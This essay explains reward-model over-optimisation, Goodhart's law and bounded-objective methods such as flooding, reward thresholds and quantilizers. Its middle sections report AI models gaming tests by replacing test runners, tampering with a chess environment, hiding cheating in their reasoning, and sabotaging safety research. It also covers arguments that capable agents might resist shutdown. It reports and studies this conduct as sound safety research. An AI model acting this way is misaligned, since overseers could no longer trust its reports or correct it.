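Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiments, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much, and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

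They then optimised a language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far this moved the model, they took the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting model and defined the distance $d$ as its square root. The true reward first rose with distance and then fell:

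$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce the true reward as the distance grows. With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the true reward would peak at 1.0 at a distance of 2, which means picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 10,000 answers would give a higher proxy score but a true reward of only 0.81.

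Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could push them further. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

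Gao and colleagues mainly blame the decline on answers that differ too much from the reward model's training data. Random noise in the proxy can't explain it. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with a higher proxy score still raises the true reward on average. For example, if the noise has half the variance of the true reward, the true reward rises on average by two thirds of any gain in the proxy score.

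Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

### The penalty for distance

Developers usually limit over-optimisation by subtracting a *distance penalty* from the reward. Training then maximises

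$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that the starting model gives a bad answer 1% of the time and a good one otherwise, and that the reward model mistakenly scores the bad answer one point higher. The optimal model then gives the bad answer this often:

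| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Factor by which the odds of the bad answer rise | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A strong penalty keeps the mistake small but also prevents most of the improvement that a sound reward would bring. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

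Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, showed that developers can calculate the best possible gain before any training. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which the optimal model changes the probability of answer $y$. Its average over the starting model's answers is 1, because probabilities add up to 1. So for any measure of quality $r'$, which may differ from the reward used in training,

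$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w\, r'] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r'] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(r', w).$$

The right-hand side can be estimated from just the starting model's answers and their scores. In tests on summarising Reddit posts and refusing harmful requests, fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt usually gave a stable estimate. Best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it at the same distance.

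The same calculation shows how a flawed reward causes harm. If the reward model overrates an answer by $\varepsilon$, the answer's weight is multiplied by an extra $e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}$. This factor grows exponentially with both $\varepsilon$ and $1/\lambda$, so halving the penalty squares it, as between the last two rows of the table. The harm stops growing once bad answers make up nearly all of the output, unless there are even worse answers to find.

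Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent, but reward models fine-tuned from the same base model tend to share mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also point out that standard ratings record which answer people preferred but not by how much. A reward model can therefore fit the ratings perfectly and still badly misjudge how much better one answer is than another.

In principle, a developer with trustworthy scores for a sample of answers could predict the damage from a flawed reward without training on it, but the sample can miss rare failures. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in a million attempts and the reward model overrates it by two points. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of containing it, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the optimal model would give that answer more than 99% of the time. In a real training run, the model has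 to produce the answer before training can reinforce it, but that may not take long, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from millions of attempts.

### Reward exploitation in recent models

Replacing the reward model with a program that checks answers removes one source of error, but the program may have loopholes, and exploiting them is called *reward hacking*. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. They designed some tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS-120B found a single trick that worked on all of them. It replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, often after writing a phrase like "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

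Models also do this when nobody has trained them to. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a strong chess program, and often tampered with the game environment after concluding that they couldn't win fairly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer a collection of isolated bugs, partly because models can now reason about how developers evaluate them.

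Training can reduce the problem. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, compared with 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 20% and 37.5% respectively. But a test only covers the kinds of cheating its designers thought of. After a series of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

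### The argument for a principled limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They say a trained model never fully attains its training objective, the objective never fully captures what the developer wants, and strong optimisation can make such gaps cause serious harm. They add that nobody can predict how much optimisation is too much, and that with capable agents the harm could include an irreversible loss of control.

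**Training never fully attains its objective.** Maier and colleagues split a model's shortfall into three parts:

$$\text{shortfall} = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}.$$

A model's error stays above the lowest possible because the algorithm stops before it finds the best parameters, the training data are finite, and a model of limited size can't represent every function. The part of this excess error due to stopping early can be negative, because stopping early can prevent overfitting and so improve performance on new data. But the total excess can't be negative, and in practice it is never zero.

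However, a model that falls short of its objective doesn't necessarily work against it. Imperfect optimisation also exploits the objective's flaws less, which by itself reduces the threat from Goodhart's law. Finite data are a more serious problem than imperfect optimisation. For example, an image model may learn to recognise insects by the leaves behind them, so it scores very well on average but fails when an insect sits on a carpet.

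**An objective can capture what a developer wants much more closely for a narrow task than for a goal like helpfulness.** People disagree about what helpfulness means and are often inconsistent themselves, so it is hard to dispute that any objective for it falls short. But if a developer wants a proof of a particular formal statement, a proof checker measures almost exactly that.

**Strong optimisation makes the gap harmful.** Maier and colleagues rely on theorems about the gap between the metric and the true goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how often this gap is extreme. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Such problems are more likely when the gap has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme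 values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) added a benign form. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the metric becomes less and less informative at the extreme, but the goal keeps improving. The paper also gives an example of the strong form, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is low. Among outcomes that score above a threshold $m$, the average value of the goal is roughly proportional to $m^{-(b-1)}$, where a larger $b$ means a thinner tail. With $b = 3$, doubling the threshold cuts this average to about a quarter.

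Maier and colleagues call the strong form a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because the metric leaves so much unconstrained. This seems plausible, but nobody has shown that it is the default. The theorems cover particular distributions, and Majka and El-Mhamdi themselves call for studies of which distributions occur in practice. Capping the metric doesn't by itself prevent harm, because a program that passes every test gets the same reward whether it is harmless or deletes the user's files.

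Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for this premise differently in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever plan leads to the highest-scoring outcome. Under their conditions, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make the objective safe. A robot with random parameters falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary score might rearrange the world. They also prove that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

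These results are about objectives that score outcomes, so they apply more to reinforcement learning than to imitating human text. They also assume that the agent maximises its score, and whether trained models do this is disputed.

**Nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand.** The best reply comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who ask how far a developer can safely optimise a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $K$ is the allowed divergence from the starting model, the gain can't exceed

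$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that a suitable method can come within a constant factor of this limit. So the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller value gives up possible gains, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward achieved with the smaller reward models rose with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A simple logarithm often fitted almost as well. Under either fit, adding data helps little. With $p = 1$, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only about 37%.

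This weakens the premise for reward models but doesn't refute it. The formula describes how a safe distance should grow, but a developer needs trusted scores to calibrate the actual number. Another model supplied those scores in these experiments, so the experiments don't test whether that model's judgements match what people want.

A developer may not need to know the breaking point in advance, though, because they could keep collecting fresh human ratings during training and stop when the ratings get worse. Maier and colleagues would answer that this approach fails if a capable model behaves well only while someone is checking, or if the first serious failure is irreversible.

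**Capable agents could escape control.** Maier and colleagues expect strongly optimised agents to acquire resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Some philosophers dispute that this tendency, called *instrumental convergence*, is inevitable. It also requires the model to have goals beyond the task at hand.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is hard to put into practice. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's size. But if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a margin is too narrow or far wider than necessary. Restricting size also wouldn't have helped in the 2022 experiments, where the larger language model peaked at about the same distance as the smaller one and larger reward models were safer. The argument supports caution about optimising any fixed, flawed reward,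 but developers can't use it to determine what level of pretraining loss would be too low.

### Does open-ended training produce open-ended goals?

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, makes the best-known case for this worry. Gradient descent keeps whatever parameters score well. On varied and difficult tasks, a model may score well by searching for plans that achieve some goal. Training would then have produced a second optimiser inside the model, and its goal could differ from the training objective as long as pursuing it led to good scores during training. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

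Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to acquire goals that are just as unintended. If even one of an AI's many goals could never be fully satisfied, the AI would keep seeking more resources.

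The metric could also lead to a limitless goal more directly. If the score can always rise, a model that stops at "good enough" scores lower than one that keeps trying, so training favours persistence. But persistence at a task isn't the same as a limitless goal. Natural selection has no upper limit on reproductive success either, yet it gave people appetites that can be satisfied, such as hunger and thirst, as well as desires with no obvious limit, such as the desire for status. An open-ended selection process can apparently produce both kinds.

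Alex Turner made the main case against the idea that models trained on reward will seek reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and that the model need not represent reward or want it. This is consistent with the policy-gradient identity, in which the reward appears only as a weight on the update and the model never has to receive it as an input.

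The case is even stronger for pretraining. The next token always comes from the document, so the model never gets a lower loss by influencing anything, and training gives it no practice in doing so. The model does learn to predict text written by people with goals, and it may imitate those people when it writes. But any goals it imitated would be human-like, with no particular connection to a low loss.

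Turner's argument shows that a model doesn't have to pursue reward, but it could still do so. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether models do. They took several checkpoints from a training run of o3 that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the automatic grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

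If the first copy used a style in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. The gap in favour of the grader grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to choose between breaking a promise and admitting it couldn't complete the task.

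So reward can become something like a target, at least in one run without safety training. Højmark and colleagues didn't try to determine whether the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Seeking approval isn't necessarily open-ended either, since a model that aims to pass the current task has achieved its aim once it passes. It would be more worrying if the model also aimed to secure high grades in future, because controlling the grader would help with that.

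### Does learning to cheat spread?

A model might learn to exploit rewards and then misbehave in situations that have nothing to do with rewards, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Three groups have since run similar experiments on open models:

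| Study | Models | How the models learned about the loopholes | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Hints in the prompt, or invented documents | 4% to 6% in the worst runs with hints, 6% to 13% with documents |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints in the prompt, with or without invented documents | Score of 0.25 to 0.36 with hints alone, 0.37 to 0.55 with documents as well |
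| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Trial and error | Almost none |

The studies used different tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that most of the models tested learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour varied a lot between models and tests. The highest rates came from a scenario in which the model could frame a colleague, which one Olmo 7B run did 65% of the time. A stronger distance penalty led the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model to more often cheat while describing an honest attempt in its written reasoning.

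In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. The model reached a cheating rate of nearly 100% within 24 updates, and its misbehaviour on unrelated tests rose at about the same time. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. A model first trained on 56,000 documents with a similar message said that reward hacking was fine, but became more misaligned than one trained without the documents.

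Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned a wider range of tricks and used some of them on new kinds of tasks. But they scored close to zero for misalignment on six tests from the Anthropic study, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Telling GPT-OSS-120B during training that cheating was evil, in the hope that disobedience would spread, had almost no effect. Both models did become misaligned after supervised training on bad examples, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general character. They suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to see it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. They also say that longer training might have given a different result.

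The effect of the prompt in Jose and Stastny's study is the best clue to the cause. The tasks and the reward were the same with and without it, so the difference must come from what the model learned to associate with cheating. Most of the rewards in these experiments were pass or fail, so the score had a clear maximum. Wider misbehaviour can therefore arise without an open-ended metric, and capping the score wouldn't by itself prevent it.

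## Can a training objective define "good enough"?

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people seldom look for the best option. Someone who needs a flat may take the first one that is dry, affordable and close to work, because viewing every flat in the city would take more time than a slightly better one is worth. Simon called this *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

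Training can also satisfice. If $r$ is a score and $\theta$ is the level that counts as good enough, an algorithm can maximise $\min(r, \theta)$ instead of $r$. Gradient descent works as usual below $\theta$, but the slope above it is zero, so further improvement isn't rewarded. This *bounded objective* takes one line of code, but it is much harder to choose $\theta$ and to predict how a model will behave once it has passed that threshold. A limit that applies only in post-training or use also leaves pretraining as open-ended as before.

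### Holding the training loss at a chosen level

*Early stopping* ends training before the training loss is as low as it could go. Developers test the model on held-out data during training and keep the version that scores best. The rule therefore maximises the held-out score instead of accepting one that is good enough. It also takes effect only if that score eventually gets worse, which often happens when a network goes over the same small dataset hundreds of times. A frontier model is trained on far more text with much less repetition, and its held-out loss usually keeps falling, so the rule might never end the run.

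*Flooding* sets an explicit level. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replaced the training loss $L$ with

$$\tilde{L} = |L - b| + b,$$

where $b$ is the chosen flood level. Above $b$ this is the ordinary loss. Below $b$ it equals $2b - L$, so the slope points the other way and the next update pushes the loss back up. With $b = 0.05$, a batch with a loss of 0.08 gets a normal update and a batch with a loss of 0.03 gets a reversed one. The loss then wanders around 0.05 for the rest of training.

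Ishida and colleagues tested this on small artificial datasets, in some of which they had deliberately flipped 10% of the labels, and on standard image collections. Some of the accuracies on new data:

| Data | Plain training | Flooding | Early stopping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping clusters, 10% of labels flipped | 78.4% | 83.6% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Spirals, 10% of labels flipped | 82.4% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 88.0% |
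| Handwritten digits (MNIST), simple network | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10), with standard refinements | 88.1% | 89.6% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Small photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), no refinements | 46.0% | 45.8% | 46.9% | 46.7% |

Flooding helped a lot when many labels were wrong and only a little, or not at all, on clean images. A likely reason is that once a network matches every training label, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident, including about the wrong labels.

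Ishida and colleagues chose the levels for better performance, not restraint. They tried up to 51 values of $b$ and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. In datasets with 10% of the labels flipped at random, the irreducible loss is at least 0.325 because the labels are partly unpredictable. The chosen levels for those datasets averaged between 0.24 and 0.32, so flooding mostly stopped the networks from going far below a loss that only memorising could achieve. In pretraining terms, it brought the held-out loss closer to its floor.

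In pretraining, the training loss and the held-out loss are nearly the same, so a flood level would be a real but wasteful limit. Under the 2022 scaling law, a model with 700 billion parameters reaches a loss of 1.9 after about 1.2 trillion tokens. If the developer planned to train on 14 trillion tokens with a flood level of 1.9, more than 90% of the computation would go to keeping the loss near that level, so it would be simpler to stop training once the loss reached 1.9.

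Holding the loss constant also wouldn't necessarily stop the model's abilities from changing. In Ishida and colleagues' experiments, networks trained at the chosen flood level often still classified every training example correctly. A model can raise its loss just by being less confident, without changing which token it ranks first. A flooded language model might therefore keep getting better at ranking tokens while its loss stayed the same.

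*Jitter* (2021), which proposes a different change to the loss, argues that searching for the flood level is slow, that no standard setting suits different models and tasks, and that the best level may change during training. Trying 11 levels, as Ishida and colleagues did for the image collections, takes 11 complete training runs. Nobody could afford that for a frontier model, although tests on smaller models might give a usable estimate of the best level.

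### Reward thresholds

A threshold has a clearer purpose in reinforcement learning from human ratings, where optimizing a learned reward too far makes answers worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to stop each reward from rising past the point where answers start to get worse, which they called its *proxy point*.

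In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a person's actual reply, and the other measured whether the response had the same intent as that reply, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of several other measures of text quality as a proxy for human judgement. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell.

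Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the starting model while holding every reward at its proxy point $\theta_i$:

$$\min_\pi \ \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] = \theta_i \ \text{ for every reward } i.$$

The algorithm gives each reward a weight and adjusts it during training. The weight rises while the reward is too low and falls if the reward overshoots. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the reward back down, much as flooding pushes the loss back up when it gets too low.

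This method reached a higher final quality than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though Moskovitz and colleagues used as many runs to tune the ordinary method as to find the proxy points. It also held up better when they trained for three times as long. Lowering the thresholds by 10% sped up early progress but reduced final quality, while raising them by 10% let the model over-optimise. The two rewards affected each other, so the best pair of thresholds differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately.

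The method needs a trusted measure of quality to locate the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues first found them by training models past the point where quality began to decline. A later version searched for them within a single run by checking quality at intervals. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the method with a language model as the reward model, repeated the search several times and kept the most conservative threshold. Overshooting the limit to find it is harmless with a small chatbot, but would be a bad approach for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

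*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea while a model is writing, without training it further. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires only that others, such as harmlessness, reach a threshold. For each new token, it takes ten candidates from the model and estimates the rewards the finished answer would get if the model continued from each. It then shifts probability towards the candidates with better estimates, ignoring any secondary reward that comfortably clears its threshold.

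To choose the threshold for harmlessness, the researchers sorted a model's answers into six bands by their reward scores, which ran from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge 20 answers in each band. It judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. GPT-4 also judged SITAlign's answers with this threshold to be at least as harmless as the baseline model's about half the time. The researchers aimed for the same 50% in their other tests.

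With that threshold, SITAlign beat a method that maximises a weighted mix of the rewards, by a margin of 22.3% in the share of answers that GPT-4 found at least as helpful as the baseline's. The margin was about 10% when the secondary quality was humour instead of harmlessness. SITAlign also scored higher on the primary reward in a third test, on summaries that had to stay faithful to their source. The other method did better on the secondary qualities, so SITAlign gained helpfulness by giving up some harmlessness or humour. That trade is sensible for humour but less comforting for harmlessness, because nearly one in ten answers above the threshold could still be harmful.

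The threshold also applies to an average. If 90% of the possible continuations score −8 and the other 10% score −30, the average is −10.2, which passes.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models a person who does almost as well as possible on average and is otherwise as random as possible. The probability that this person picks an option is then proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the option's reward and a higher $\beta$ means higher standards. The best solution under a distance penalty has the same form. Averages are therefore risky, because someone whose choices are good enough on average by a flawed score may still pick an overrated option most of the time.

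SITAlign still maximises its main reward, limited only by a distance penalty. Its designers leave open whether thresholds of this kind reduce over-optimisation.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour, however high an unusual action scores. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the agent starts with a distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do in the same situation. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from, for example, the top 10% or 1%.

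Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ under ordinary behaviour, and $q$ for the fraction the agent keeps. The actions in the top fraction had a total probability of $q$. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by $q$, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. So its probability for any action, $Q(a)$, is at most $D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

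$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of ordinary behaviour. Suppose that ordinary behaviour leads to a disaster once in a million decisions. With $q = 1\%$, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand decisions, and reaches that rate only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would cause a disaster every time if that action were disastrous.

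A quantilizer protects against rare mistakes in the score much better than a distance penalty does. With a weak penalty, the model in the earlier example almost always gave the overrated one-in-a-million answer. A 1% quantilizer would give it at most once in ten thousand attempts, even if the reward model's score for it were a thousand points too high.

The cost is a lower score. If the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution, the trade-off looks like this:

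| Fraction kept | Average score, in standard deviations above ordinary | Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (pure imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each tenfold cut in $q$ adds less to the score than the last but makes the guarantee ten times weaker, so a careful operator would probably stop cutting $q$ early.

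But a brilliant idea can be as rare as a disaster. If people would think of a certain plan once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer chooses it at most once in ten million. Setting $q$ to one in a billion would remove that limit, but the guarantee would then give no protection against any disaster that ordinary behaviour causes at least once in a billion decisions. A quantilizer can perform as well as a highly skilled person on a very good day, but it is poorly suited to finding ideas that no person would think of, which is much of what developers want from frontier AI.

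The guarantee also covers only a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and the agent applies a 1% quantilizer to each. Each quantilizer can make an action up to 100 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million sequence could become certain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by quantilizing the whole course of action. It proves that an algorithm can find the solution in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning, but the proof covers only environments with a finite number of states.

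Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied when a quantilizer's guarantee is useful. If the score may leave out harms but can't leave out large benefits, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee of any strategy. If the score may also leave out large benefits, the guarantee disappears. For example, suppose half of the ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. These effects cancel out on average in ordinary behaviour, but a quantilizer whose top-scoring actions all come from the harmful half causes a hidden harm of 1,000 every time. In that situation, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

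Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, each with a flawed score. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley quickly, but the score rewarded being further to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In a pinball game, the score was genuine, but Carey wanted to rule out a trick in which the ball bounces between two bumpers forever. People had recorded between 380 and 3,835 rounds of each game for the agents to imitate.

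Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than it each time. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with $q = 1\%$. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, probably because they had a limited number of recordings to learn from and keeping only the best ones left even fewer. One of those two games was Pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee, so the guarantee was a poor predictor of where the method would help.

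A quantilizer needs a source of ordinary actions, and a pretrained language model is a natural one because it imitates what people write. Best-of-n sampling from such a model is already close to a quantilizer. An answer can be picked only if it is among the samples, so picking the best of 100 raises any answer's probability at most a hundredfold, the same limit as for a 1% quantilizer. But the quality of the imitation depends on the pretraining loss, which is an open-ended objective, so a developer who wanted a better quantilizer would have a reason to keep lowering the loss.

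### Aiming for a range

Some researchers give the agent a set of acceptable results instead of a score to raise. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call this set an *aspiration* in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. For instance, the instruction to buy ten apples or oranges in any combination, for at most one euro each, defines a set of acceptable values for the number of apples, the number of oranges and the cost. Buying eleven pieces of fruit would be as wrong as buying nine, since both fall outside the set.

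The agent needs a model of its environment to calculate which average results are possible after each action. Suppose there is just one quantity and its average should be 5. The agent first picks an action on other grounds, such as safety, and calculates that averages between 6 and 8 are possible after it. To balance this, it finds a second action after which averages between 1 and 4 are possible. It then chooses between the two with equal probability, aiming for 6 after the first and 4 after the second, which keeps the overall average at 5. The figure for the chosen action becomes the target for the next step. Dima and colleagues prove that this always works if the original target was achievable.

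An average of 5 could still mean 0 half the time and 10 the other half. But the method leaves the agent a lot of freedom in choosing actions, and Dima and colleagues suggest using that freedom to make the agent more cautious. The agent could prefer actions that make the result less variable, that stay close to how people do the task, or that avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause chaos. They advise having the agent choose at random, with a preference for safer actions, rather than maximise these qualities, because a random adequate action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

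The agent still has to do some optimisation to work out what is possible. With one quantity, it calculates the strategies that would give the highest and lowest averages, then aims for an average between them. The proofs cover small environments in which no situation recurs. Dima and colleagues report only preliminary results with learned strategies, and only for a single quantity.

*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) starts from Simon's original reason for satisficing, that searching takes time and effort. An ordinary agent keeps exploring until it has found the best strategy, even when it could find a decent one far sooner. The paper's agent has a setting for how close to the best it should try to get. At each step, it looks for an action that meets that standard and that it can identify with as little information as possible.

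In one test, three rivers met at the starting point, and the largest reward lay at the top of the river with the strongest current. Agents with a low setting settled for a smaller reward up an easier river. With one of the intermediate settings, the agent learned to reach the largest reward sooner than an agent that always pursued the best strategy. Satisficing therefore doesn't always reduce performance, because a less exhaustive search sometimes finds the best strategy faster. But the right setting differs from problem to problem, and the tests used only small artificial worlds. The method saves effort, and Arumugam and colleagues don't present it as a safety measure.

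### How a limit can fail

An agent with a modest goal may still use extreme means. If its goal is to earn at least $1,000, it could still commit fraud or earn a billion. MIRI discusses a more worrying possibility, that a satisficer might build a maximiser because maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold. A bounded goal can also become open-ended if the agent has to be as sure as possible of achieving it. An agent whose goal is to have ten oranges would then have a reason to buy twenty and guard them, because its probability of success can always get a little closer to 1.

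Quantilizers and aspirations each solve part of this problem. People rarely respond to a request by building a powerful maximiser, so a quantilizer that imitates people would rarely do so either. An aspiration has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and it requires an acceptable average rather than certainty. Neither solution applies to a simple pass mark like $\min(r, \theta)$, which gives every action above the threshold the same score, so the model's choice among them depends on what it learned earlier.

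Every limit also depends on something its designers have to trust. Moskovitz and colleagues needed a true measure of quality to set their thresholds, and SITAlign relies on GPT-4's judgement. A quantilizer can tolerate a bad score, but it needs a safe distribution of ordinary actions, and Dima and colleagues' agent needs an accurate model of its environment. A developer can allow for some error by setting the limit cautiously. In Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments, a threshold 10% too low reduced quality somewhat but avoided over-optimisation. Without some trusted measurements, though, developers can only guess how cautious to be.

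Further training can also undo a limit. If a developer stopped pretraining at a loss of 1.9, anyone with the model's parameters and enough computing power could resume it. SITAlign isn't part of the model, so a user who runs the model without it gets the original behaviour.

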